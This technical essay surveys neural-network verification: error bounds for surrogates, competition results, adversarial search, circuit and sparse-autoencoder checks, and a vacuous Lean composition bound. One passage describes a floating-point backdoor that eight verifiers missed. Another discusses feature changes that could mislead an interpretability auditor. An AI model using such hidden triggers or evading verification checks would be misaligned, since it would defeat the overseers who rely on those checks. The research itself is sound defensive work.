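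These lines can give a very loose bound even when the surrogate is a perfect copy. Let f and g both be ReLU(x) on the interval from −1 to 1. The upper line for f is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line for g is αx, so the difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. The best choice, α = 1/2, gives an error bound of 1/2, although the true error is zero. LeCates and Wu search for good values of α with gradient descent, but no value gives a better bound here. Splitting the interval at zero reduces the bound to zero, because each ReLU is linear on either side.

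*Differential verification* tracks the difference between the surrogate and the original network in every layer, alongside the range of each. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that if the resulting limits on the output difference are smaller than ε, the difference is too. The outputs of two ReLUs never differ by more than their inputs do. For a perfect copy, the difference starts at zero and stays zero through every layer. The method works when the surrogate's layers correspond to the original's, as in a copy with slightly altered weights, but a Python program that imitates an attention head has no such layers to compare.

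A much cruder bound comes from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance.

### Splitting in many dimensions

Modern verifiers combine these relaxations with a systematic form of splitting called *branch and bound*. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates a bound for the whole domain and stops if that bound proves the claim. If not, it cuts the domain in half, discards each half for which it can prove the claim, and cuts the others again. It can cut the longest side, or the side whose width times the input's coefficient in the linear bound is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The claim is proved when no pieces remain. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

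The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose x has d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and let f be the average of ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(1 − xᵢ) over all of them. It still equals 1 everywhere. On any box, interval arithmetic proves an error of at most the average length of the box's sides. For a bound of 0.01, that average can be at most 0.01, and the volume of such a box is at most 0.01ᵈ. Covering the whole domain therefore takes at least 100ᵈ boxes:

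| Number of inputs | Boxes needed for an error bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 768 | 10¹⁵³⁶ |

The blocks of GPT-2 small pass on a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Cutting each side of a box of these vectors once gives 2⁷⁶⁸ smaller boxes, or about 10²³¹. A computer that had checked a billion boxes a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶.

The linear relaxation still proves zero error in one pass, however many inputs there are. High-dimensional proofs therefore depend on tight relaxations and use splitting only for what those leave unsettled. Verifiers can also split on neurons instead of inputs, treating a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately. The number of cases then depends on the number of undecided ReLUs rather than the number of inputs, but it can still double with each undecided ReLU.

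### An early bound for a whole domain

In most early work on verification, researchers checked whether a network's answer stays the same when one particular input changes slightly. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, instead bounded a network's error over every input of interest, which they present as the first result of its kind. Their network estimates the camera's position from a picture of a road. Here the network is the surrogate, and the true position serves as the original.

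The pictures have 32 × 32 pixels, so a grid over all possible pictures would have far too many tiles to check. But in this simulated world only two numbers determine the picture: the camera's sideways offset from the center line, from −40 to 40 units of about 5 centimeters, and its viewing angle, from −60 to 60 degrees. Yang and Rinard divided this two-dimensional space into 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees.

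For each tile, they calculated the range of brightness that each pixel could take. These ranges form a box that contains every picture the camera could produce from that tile. They then used an exact solver to find the smallest and largest estimates the network could give for any picture in the box. If the true offset in a tile lies between l and u, and the network's estimate lies between l′ and u′, the error in that tile is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′. The largest such value over all tiles is a global error bound.

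To see how tight the bounds were, Yang and Rinard also measured the network's errors on a fine grid of camera positions.

| Quantity | Largest error found by sampling | Proved error bound | Bound as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset (units) | 9.12 | 12.66 | 15.8 percent |
| Viewing angle (degrees) | 4.08 | 7.13 | 5.9 percent |

The true worst error for the offset is therefore between about 46 and 63 centimeters, on a range of 4 meters. But on 99 percent of the tiled space, the proved bound for the offset is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimeters. If all camera positions are equally likely, this proves coverage of at least 99 percent within that tolerance.

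The gap between the columns has two main causes. The network's estimate and the true position both vary within a tile, and the calculation compares their most distant values, so even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1. The box around each tile also contains pictures that the camera could never take. Smaller tiles reduce both effects but increase the number of problems to solve. At a tile size of 0.1, the 3.84 million optimization problems took about 15 hours on 40 processors. Tiles larger than 0.2 also took longer in total, because more undecided ReLUs made each problem harder.

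The method is practical only when there are few variables. If the camera's height could also vary and Yang and Rinard divided it into 800 steps, the calculation would take about 500 days at the same speed per tile.

### What verifiers handle in 2026

The 2026 competition tested 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in its main track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

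The problems differ greatly in the size of the network and of the region that the claim covers.

| Problem set | Region covered | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems (cersyve) | Every state in a bounded space | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Taxiing controller and linear surrogate (LinearizeNN) | Separate regions of the state space | 203,000 | 4 |
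| Small image transformers (ViT) | Tiny changes to single images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | Changes to between one and all of the values in single images | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The claims about networks with many inputs cover only the regions around single images, and the claims that cover a whole state space are for networks with at most six inputs. A surrogate for a component with a few inputs can thus have a proven bound over its full domain, but a surrogate for a transformer block usually can't.

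The transformers in the competition are also much simpler than the ones people use. Their designers limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with a simpler one. For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to attention in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Its tests of the first layer cover small changes around each sample in 480 cases (five samples, 12 heads and eight token positions). It extends the method to the second layer, again with five samples. These proofs hold only for inputs close to the few samples tested.

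Much of what verifiers can prove depends on splitting and exact solving. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample and then calculates bounds without any splitting, proved 544 claims, compared with the winner's 1,982. But even with 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained with the aim of making proofs possible, including 14 percent of the problems for one of the six networks.

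Verifiers can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports that none exists usually doesn't supply a proof that a separate program could check. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers and problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. It recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and none for Vibecheck, counting missing counterexamples as incorrect. A longer-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is to have the tools produce such proofs.

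One competition entry, SobolBox, is not designed to be sound. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a claim holds if the range it has found contains no violation. The true maximum may be larger than the largest output it finds. The competition still credited it with 204 correct verdicts that a claim holds, because unproved verdicts can often be correct.

### The domain and the specification

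A proof covers only the domain its author wrote down, and users can easily supply inputs outside it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For a library that supports RISC-V processors, the proof establishes that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs.

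A limit on size is at least easy to check before each use. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether their simulated camera could have taken a given picture. They can check whether the picture falls inside one of their boxes. If it does, the network's estimate for it is close to the estimate for some picture the camera could have taken. A photograph with a car on the road would probably fall outside all the boxes, so the bound of 12.66 wouldn't apply.

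The domain can also differ from the set of inputs people care about. In one set of competition problems, the goal is to determine whether a small classifier recognizes every rewording of a sentence, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. The designers generated rewordings, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

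A proof may establish a property other than the one that matters. A classifier that gives the same label to every slightly altered version of a picture may be giving the wrong label each time. A small error bound also doesn't guarantee that the original and the surrogate have the same highest output. If the original's highest output leads the next by more than 2ε, an L∞ error of at most ε can't change which is highest. With a smaller lead, the surrogate's highest output may be a different one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* treats agreement on the highest output as a separate property with its own check.

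### Bounds that are too loose

If the outputs of both the original and the surrogate always lie between 0 and 1, a proof that the surrogate's error is at most 1 is correct but adds no information. Such a bound is called *vacuous*. A vacuous bound doesn't show that the surrogate is bad, since interval arithmetic gave a bound of 1 for a surrogate with no error.

The looseness of a bound depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Relusplitter, another source of competition problems, makes a claim harder to prove by rewriting the network to have more undecided ReLUs without changing the function it computes.

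The same dependence can help someone building a surrogate who can choose its form. Li and colleagues describe *certified training*, which calculates the verifier's bound during training and adjusts the weights to improve it. For a simulated two-dimensional drone, this produced a controller five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Researchers have also begun to run verifiers on circuits and on simpler networks built to replace parts of larger ones.

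### The proved network and the deployed one

Most verifiers reason about a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. LeCates and Wu state that the guarantees of their tool, like those of other leading verifiers, hold only "modulo floating-point rounding".

Rounding makes the result depend on the precision and on the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, while in double precision it is 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a neuron that performs such a sum and used it as the trigger for a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. One version of the network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in single precision and 0.11 percent in double precision.

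Other versions behaved differently depending on the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. One network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was right 98.11 percent of the time when given ten images at once and 0.11 percent when given one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then gave these networks to eight well-known verifiers, some in several configurations. All detected the backdoor that reacted to the number of images, but none detected the one that depended on precision. They also all missed an order-dependent backdoor that was harder to trigger and did not activate in any of the environments tested.

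The verifiers were designed to handle rounding carefully, but only so that their calculations would give correct limits for the real-number network. Szász and colleagues prove that such limits can exclude a value that the deployed network produces. A guarantee for the deployed network would have to account for its precision, rounding and order of operations. This is much easier if the system performs the operations in the same order every time.

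These examples were deliberately built to mislead. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, so a bound with some margin may well still hold. In borderline cases, the competition accepts a counterexample whose output violates the claim only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but doesn't let it overturn another tool's proof.

In BlockCert's copied blocks, all of the error comes from rounding. Each copy is identical to its block in real-number arithmetic, so differential verification would give a bound of zero, although the errors Andric measured are not zero. A global error bound for the deployed programs would have to cover rounding in both the block and its copy, which the real-number proof leaves out.

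## Searching for the worst input

A tester who has no proved limit on the rounding error in BlockCert's copies can still look for inputs that make it large. Any error the search turns up is a floor under the true worst error ε*, just as the largest error in a random sample is. A verifier approaches ε* from above. If x′ is the worst input that a search has found and ε is a proved bound, then

e(x′) ≤ ε* ≤ ε

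### Climbing toward large errors

A directed search, which researchers call an *attack*, usually finds larger errors than random sampling. The standard attack on neural networks is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the domain and calculates how the error would change if each input value changed slightly. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any value that has left the domain, and repeats. The researcher runs it from several starting points and keeps the largest error.

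For example, suppose the input is 100 numbers between 0 and 1 and the error equals their average. The worst error is 1, when every number is 1. Random inputs have averages close to 0.5, and the largest error among 1,000 of them is typically about 0.59. An attack that raises every number by 0.05 at each step reaches the worst error within 20 steps.

An attack that finds an error above the tolerance τ disproves the claim that every input is within τ. If the verified bound is at most τ, the claim is true. If τ lies between the largest error the attack found and the verified bound, the claim remains open. The width of that gap isn't enough to tell whether the attack was too weak or the verifier too loose.

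*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the same bracket for the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every small alteration. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images and a verifier proves that 55 are safe. The true share is then between 55 and 70 percent, and the other 15 images are undecided.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

An attack searches for the worst input by following increases in the error. In the example of one fault among 65,536 inputs, the error is zero on every other input, so the attack has no increase to follow and does no better than guessing.

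Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, deliberately built networks with such faults. They trained 26 small classifiers, with 10 to 75 input values, to give a wrong answer at chosen points, while correcting any other errors an attack could find nearby. They then searched the region around each original input with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a package of several attacks. The search found no counterexample in 206 regions that they knew contained one.

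The planted points were hard to find because the errors there were marginal. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, changing each input value by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the right answer, while the regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction.

A failed attack doesn't support a confidence bound on coverage either, because each point it tests depends on the previous one. The random starting points could support such a bound, but only for the distribution they were drawn from.

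The upper limit can also be wrong if the verifier has a bug. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 regions, and three of them wrongly reported some regions as proven to contain no counterexample. One of the three, the 2023 version of Marabou, did so for 19 of the 20 regions belonging to small vision transformers. In that year's verification competition, Marabou had reported a proof for every problem in a set about vision transformers, and no other participant had a counterexample. The false results from the other two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, came from a shared library that wrongly assumed two settings of a pooling layer were always equal. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

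According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the competition adopted these problems in 2025 to test whether verifiers are sound.

### The worst of a million pairs

Gradient steps don't work directly on text, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Researchers can instead sample many inputs and study the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three published language-model circuits. The first names the recipient of an object, the task that Sutter and Asiaee also used. The second predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and the third completes phrases such as "the war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year.

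To run a circuit, they gave the rest of the network values from a second, "corrupted" prompt. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, for a million pairs. For each pair they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | Largest divergence found |
|---|---|---|
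| Recipient of an object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Function parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst cases followed patterns. The recipient circuit often failed when the object was a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the parameter circuit shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The year circuit held up better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst pairs.

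These maxima are lower bounds on the worst case, and a wider search could raise them, since the recipient prompts use only eight different objects. The million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as 1,000 independent draws when they calculate confidence. Some of the divergence arises because this test is harder than the circuits' original evaluations, which paired each prompt with a closely matched corrupted one.

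### Circuits that match on three images

Researchers can use a verifier to determine whether a circuit that matches the full network on example inputs also matches it on every input close to them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan extracted circuits from four image networks. Their procedure starts with the whole network and sets the output of its components (neurons or image filters) to zero one at a time. It permanently removes a component if the remaining circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's. For the three classifiers, they compared the score of the correct class.

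They ran the procedure with two checks. The sampling version compares the circuit with the network on three images. The verified version runs α,β-CROWN on a combined network containing the circuit and the original network, to prove that the two match on every image whose pixels all lie within a set radius of those in one of the three images. They ran both versions on about 100 sets of three images per network, then tested the circuits from the sampling version over the same regions around the images.

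| Network | Radius | Average size, sampling | Average size, verified | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, verified | Sampling circuits that held over the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.015 | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes | 46.5 percent |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01 | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 19.2 percent |
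| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.001 | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 27.6 percent |
| TaxiNet (runway pictures) | 0.005 | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 9.5 percent |

All the circuits from the verified version held over the whole region, but only because the procedure builds them to do so. They needed only one to three more components on average, which is the more useful finding. But the runway network has only eight filters, so a circuit that keeps 6.8 of them is hardly simpler than the whole network. The percentages leave out the 1 to 5 percent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

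The sampling version used only three images. Even if they had been a random test of a finished circuit, passing all three would show only that coverage is at least 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The actual evidence is weaker, because the procedure also used those images to choose the circuit. A version that ran an attack before removing each component would be a stronger baseline to compare with the verifier.

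The procedure also keeps removing components as long as the error on the three images is acceptable, so the final error tends to be just below the limit, and a tiny change to an image can then push it over. The percentages measure how often the error exceeded the tolerance but not by how much, so some of the circuits that failed may have exceeded it only slightly.

The results depend heavily on the radius. For handwritten digits, 46 percent of the sampling circuits held at a radius of 0.005 and none did at 0.05. Over the same range, the verified circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network. A looser tolerance can raise or lower the share of circuits that hold, because it also lets the procedure remove more components. Raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 3 increased the share from 15.6 to 34 percent for digits, but raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 reduced the share from 32.1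 to 6.1 percent for runway pictures.

The results also depended on what the circuit had to match. When it only had to keep the correct digit ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original lead, 73 percent of the sampling circuits held, compared with 6 percent when all ten scores had to stay within 4 of the network's.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan also questioned the practice of setting removed components to zero. In another experiment, they kept the circuit's image fixed and let the removed components take any value that the full network could produce on nearby images. Circuits built by setting removed components to zero stayed within tolerance in 38 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the network, and circuits built by setting them to average values did so in 33 to 63 percent.

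### Features that change under rewording

Language models are too large for this procedure, but verifiers can handle some of the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of them. A *sparse autoencoder* converts the vector that a model passes between two layers into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. A *transcoder* uses the same kind of list to reconstruct the output of a block's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Researchers call the entries in the list features and give them labels such as "mold growth". An auditor might read the labels of the active features to see what a request is about.

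In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff examined whether these surrogates stay accurate when a sentence is reworded. They picked a word with many meanings in each of 1,000 sentences and rewrote the text before it at three levels. The minor level replaces one word with a synonym, the medium level replaces all the earlier content words, and at the major level a language model rephrases the sentence. They then ran every version through the model. The domain for a sentence at a given layer is the smallest box containing the resulting vectors.

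To measure how stable the features are, they ran PGD inside each box and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. They scored the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the score at the worst layer was 0.27 for minor rewording, or about 8 or 9 shared features out of 20, and 0.05 for major rewording, or about 2. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, were more stable, with scores of 0.62 and 0.33.

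These scores concern the features. Ladner and Althoff measured the surrogate's error separately, in the L∞ norm. They bounded the worst error from below by running PGD for 200 steps from four starting points, and from above by using a verifier on the difference network. They lowered the proposed upper bound until the verifier could no longer prove it. This took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

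At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verified error bound for the sparse autoencoder was below 1, about as large as the changes that the attacks caused in the model's own vectors. Both the bounds and the errors that PGD found were much larger at later layers, so the surrogates do become less accurate with depth, and a loose verifier can't be the whole explanation. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders because they have to imitate a calculation, not just reproduce their input.

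For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the bracket widens as the box gets larger.

| Rewording | Median error found by PGD | Median verified bound | Bound divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.055 | 0.225 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.097 | 0.727 | 7 |
| Major | 0.187 | 1.935 | 10 |

This autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, and the verifier has to allow for every feature that might be among them. It could not determine whether about 5,300 features would be kept with minor rewording, or nearly all of them with major rewording. Ladner and Althoff think this step causes most of the extra width.

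They then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's own estimate of the error as part of the training objective. The verified bound fell by about 90 percent, but its median was still about 50, and it was above 800 for a quarter of the sentences. The retrained autoencoder used an average of 14 features per token instead of 74, but it reconstructed unaltered sentences slightly less well.

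The benefit of retraining also depended on the size of the domain. When Ladner and Althoff replaced the boxes with regions of a fixed radius, retraining reduced the median bound from 320 to 95 at a radius of 0.1 but raised it from 11 to 30 at a radius of 0.01.

Even after retraining, the proof guaranteed only that 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features would stay among the top 20 throughout the box. This is a minimum, so more may stay in practice. Some changes in the features are also expected, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word for 21 percent of the minor rewordings, and an accurate surrogate should change when the model does. A surrogate that always showed the same 20 features would get a perfect stability score but reveal nothing about the model.

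The proofs apply to one layer at a time, because Ladner and Althoff built a separate box at each layer from the rewordings they had run. They didn't prove that every vector in one layer's box leads to a vector in the next layer's box. They estimate that the boxes at layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small for this to hold. A rewording they hadn't run could therefore produce a vector outside the box at some layer, and the bound there wouldn't apply to it.

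### Vectors that match no sentence

A box around rewordings also contains vectors that no text produces, so an attack that succeeds inside the box may not correspond to any real input. One of Ladner and Althoff's examples is a request to describe how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" is one of the rewordings that defined the box. PGD found a vector in the box where none of the four biology-related features was still among the autoencoder's eight strongest. Ladner and Althoff give no sentence that produces this vector, so the example doesn't establish that the change of word would fool an auditor.

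Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. They work with classifiers that read a whole sentence as one vector. They note that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. If the region is a small ball around one sentence, a verifier can often prove the claim, but the ball may contain no other sentence. A larger ball contains more sentences but makes the proof harder.

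The objection affects the two sides of the bracket differently. If every real text leads to a vector in the box, then

worst error on real texts ≤ worst error in the box ≤ ε

A verified error bound for the box therefore still holds for real texts, even if most of the box contains none, though the bound may be much larger than necessary. An error found by an attack is only a lower bound on the worst error in the box. To get a lower bound for real texts, a researcher has to run actual sentences, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did.

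Changing the shape of the region helps with both problems. Casadio and colleagues drew boxes around rewordings, as the competition's chatbot problems do, and could rotate the boxes to fit more closely. These boxes were easier to verify than balls around single sentences and contained more of the new rewordings. A box can still include a sentence with a different meaning. One language model reworded a question about whether the speaker was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A classifier that treats everything in the box as a question about being human would misclassify this sentence, and the mistake would count as correct in the proof.

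A version of the objection applies to images. Ordinary image files store each color value as one of 256 levels, so if the values run from 0 to 1, neighboring levels are about 0.004 apart. Hadad, Katz and Bassan used a smaller radius, 0.001, for traffic signs. On this scale, the region around a stored image contains no other image that such a file could hold, so the failures there occur only on inputs with finer gradations.

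### Fresh prompts and a solver

A claim about a finite list of prompts avoids the problem, since every item on the list is a text. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses such lists to study two simple behaviors in a modified model of GPT-2's size. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. In the other, it has to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Only the choice between the two candidates counts.

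A pilot data set of 128 prompts contained only 16 templates, each repeated eight times. If all 128 prompts had been independent tests, a perfect score would have supported coverage of at least 97.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, but 16 passes support only 83 percent. Somani kept the pilot's records but did not use them as evidence that the circuits would work on other prompts.

The main experiments had three rounds. In each, Somani selected circuits using development prompts and tested them once on fresh prompts. Somani then added the fresh prompts to the development set for the next round.

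| Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit, correct on fresh prompts | Bracket circuit, correct on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit from the first round was correct on every development prompt but failed on nine new ones. In the last round it passed, but only because the selection had kept 340 connections and all 144 attention heads, so it was no longer a small part of the network. The quote circuit, with 17 connections, failed on one prompt.

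A circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 passes all 256 prompts in a fresh random test about 61 percent of the time. The quote circuits' two perfect scores in the earlier rounds are therefore compatible with the failure in the last one, though Somani selected a new circuit in each round.

In a separate experiment, Somani wrote short programs to describe two circuits, one for tracking quotes and one for counting brackets, from other researchers' work on networks with few connections. Both programs agreed with the circuits on 100 percent of the data used to choose them. Somani then trained a small ReLU network to reproduce each circuit's answers over a limited set of inputs, and used a *solver* to check whether the program and the network disagreed on any of those inputs. A solver either finds an example that meets every one of a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none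 exists.

For the bracket program, the solver proved agreement on every input in the set. For the quote program, it returned a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program closed this text with a double quotation mark, while the circuit used a single one. The text is odd, but it lies inside the declared domain, so the program does not completely describe the circuit. This doesn't rule out a better program, because Somani searched only among programs of a restricted form.

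After the three rounds of testing, Somani stopped looking for a small exact circuit in the existing model and built one for the quote task. Somani replaced an attention head with a program and adjusted only the weights that carry the program's output. The resulting circuit has three connections, running from the input to one feed-forward part, then to the program, then to the output. Its domain is the 1,280 prompts from the last round, both development and fresh. The circuit chose correctly on all of them, and the whole check took 67 seconds.

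For a finite list, running every prompt would have been enough to establish this. Exact arithmetic also allowed Somani to prove a claim about infinitely many vectors. Just before the output, the circuit has a vector r, and the score of each candidate mark t is u_t · r plus a constant, where u_t is a list of weights. Let m be the lead of the correct mark y over the other one. If every coordinate of r changes by at most η, the lead can fall by

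η · ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of weights. Some change of this size causes exactly this fall, so the floor and the upper limit coincide. The choice is safe for every η below m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁. This value was at least 0.01515 on all 1,280 prompts, above the 0.01 that Somani had set as the target.

The proof covers only the rebuilt circuit on those prompts, not the model Somani started with. The list includes every prompt Somani used to build and adjust the circuit, so the perfect score is no evidence about other prompts. A solver had already found an input that violates the claim in an earlier set of synthetic texts with a maximum length of three. That input is not on the list.

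## Putting measured errors into a proved theorem

BlockCert tests each block of a model separately, so its certificates don't show how far the stitched model can differ from the original. Andric uses a composition theorem, verified in the proof checker Lean, to relate the block errors to this difference, and then applies it to errors measured on ten prompts. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion about a real model can be no better supported than those measurements.

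### The theorem and its proof

Number the blocks from 0 to N − 1, and write Bᵢ for the original's block i and B̂ᵢ for its surrogate. The theorem has two premises:

- For every input x, the outputs of Bᵢ and B̂ᵢ differ by at most εᵢ.
- Both Bᵢ and B̂ᵢ have a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ, so moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most Lᵢ times that distance.

If both hold for every block, then for every input the final outputs of the two models differ by at most

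Σ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_{N−1}, summed over i from 0 to N − 1

Each block's error counts once, multiplied by the constants of all the blocks after it.

The proof follows the gap between the two models from block to block. Let xᵢ be what enters block i in the original, x̂ᵢ what enters it in the stitched model, and dᵢ the distance between them. Both models start from the same input, so d₀ is zero. After block i,

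dᵢ₊₁ ≤ ‖B̂ᵢ(x̂ᵢ) − B̂ᵢ(xᵢ)‖ + ‖B̂ᵢ(xᵢ) − Bᵢ(xᵢ)‖ ≤ Lᵢdᵢ + εᵢ

The first term is the old gap multiplied by Lᵢ, the most the surrogate can stretch it. The second is the error this block adds. Applying the inequality N times gives the theorem. For example, with three blocks, errors of 0.01 and constants of 3, the gap is at most 0.01 after the first block, 0.04 after the second and 0.13 after the third.

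The proof uses less than its premises provide, because it compares the two blocks only at xᵢ, a vector that the original produces. BlockCert measures the error at the same vector. For a traced prompt, the measurement therefore supplies the εᵢ that the proof uses, provided that the recorded figure is the maximum. For any other prompt, BlockCert has not measured the error at xᵢ.

### What fills the premises

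Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If someone assumed an error of zero for every block, Lean would also accept the conclusion that the stitched model has no error.

The first premise, which Andric calls "local soundness", covers every vector in the space, but BlockCert measures "empirical local soundness" on 251 tokens. Andric describes the certificates as data-restricted evidence for the premises and the Lipschitz property as a modeling assumption.

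Andric computes the constant for attention from the sizes of the weight matrices. For the feed-forward part of five blocks, the verifier auto-LiRPA proves a constant that holds only within a ball of radius 1. Two vectors in such a ball are at most 2 apart, but the stitched model's vectors differed from the original's by up to 2.13, so the proved constant may not cover the largest differences.

Rounding, the source of all the measured errors, causes a separate problem because it makes a function change in small jumps. Two inputs that differ only in the last digit can give outputs that differ by much more than Lᵢ times the distance between them. A repaired version would use the Lipschitz constant of the real-number block and add to εᵢ a proved bound on the rounding error of both programs.

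### A bound of 10¹⁰⁶

Andric lists the values for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks. The block constant is (1 + attention constant) × feed-forward constant, where the 1 accounts for the vector that passes around the attention layer unchanged.

| Block | Error entered as εᵢ | Attention constant | Feed-forward constant | Block constant Lᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
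| 10 | 0.011 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

Suppose the model consisted of these five blocks alone. Block 20 would add 0.041 to the bound, because no block follows it. Block 15 would add 0.024 × 490,000, or about 12,000, and block 0 would add

0.0020 × 210,000 × 180,000 × 160,000 × 490,000 ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁸

Nearly the whole bound therefore comes from block 0, which has the smallest error in the table.

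The table lists no constants for the other 17 blocks. If all 22 blocks had the smallest constant in the table, 160,000, the bound would be about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶. With the geometric mean of the five listed constants, it would be about 10¹¹². The largest difference Andric measured at any layer was 2.13.

A bound of 10¹⁰⁶ is vacuous because any two models that run in single precision without overflowing satisfy it. The largest number that single precision can represent is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Andric acknowledges that the bound is many orders of magnitude above the observed error and compares this gap to the usual one between certified Lipschitz bounds and actual errors.

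The gap arises because the theorem multiplies worst cases. Each constant is set by the input and the direction of change that one block stretches most. The error could grow by the full product only if it left each block pointing in the direction that the next block stretches most, 21 times in a row.

### If no block enlarged errors

When every Lᵢ is at most 1, the theorem's bound becomes the sum of the errors, which is small enough to test.

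The five listed errors add up to 0.085. Even if all 22 blocks had the largest of them, 0.041, the sum would be only 0.9, but the stitched model reached 2.13. So either some constants are above 1 or some errors are larger than the listed ones.

Larger errors are plausible because some of the listed "worst-case" errors are probably means. If the true maxima averaged only 0.097 per block, the total could reach 2.13 without any stretching.

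Slight stretching would also be enough. If every block had an error of 0.041 and a constant of 1.075, the bound would be about 2.13.

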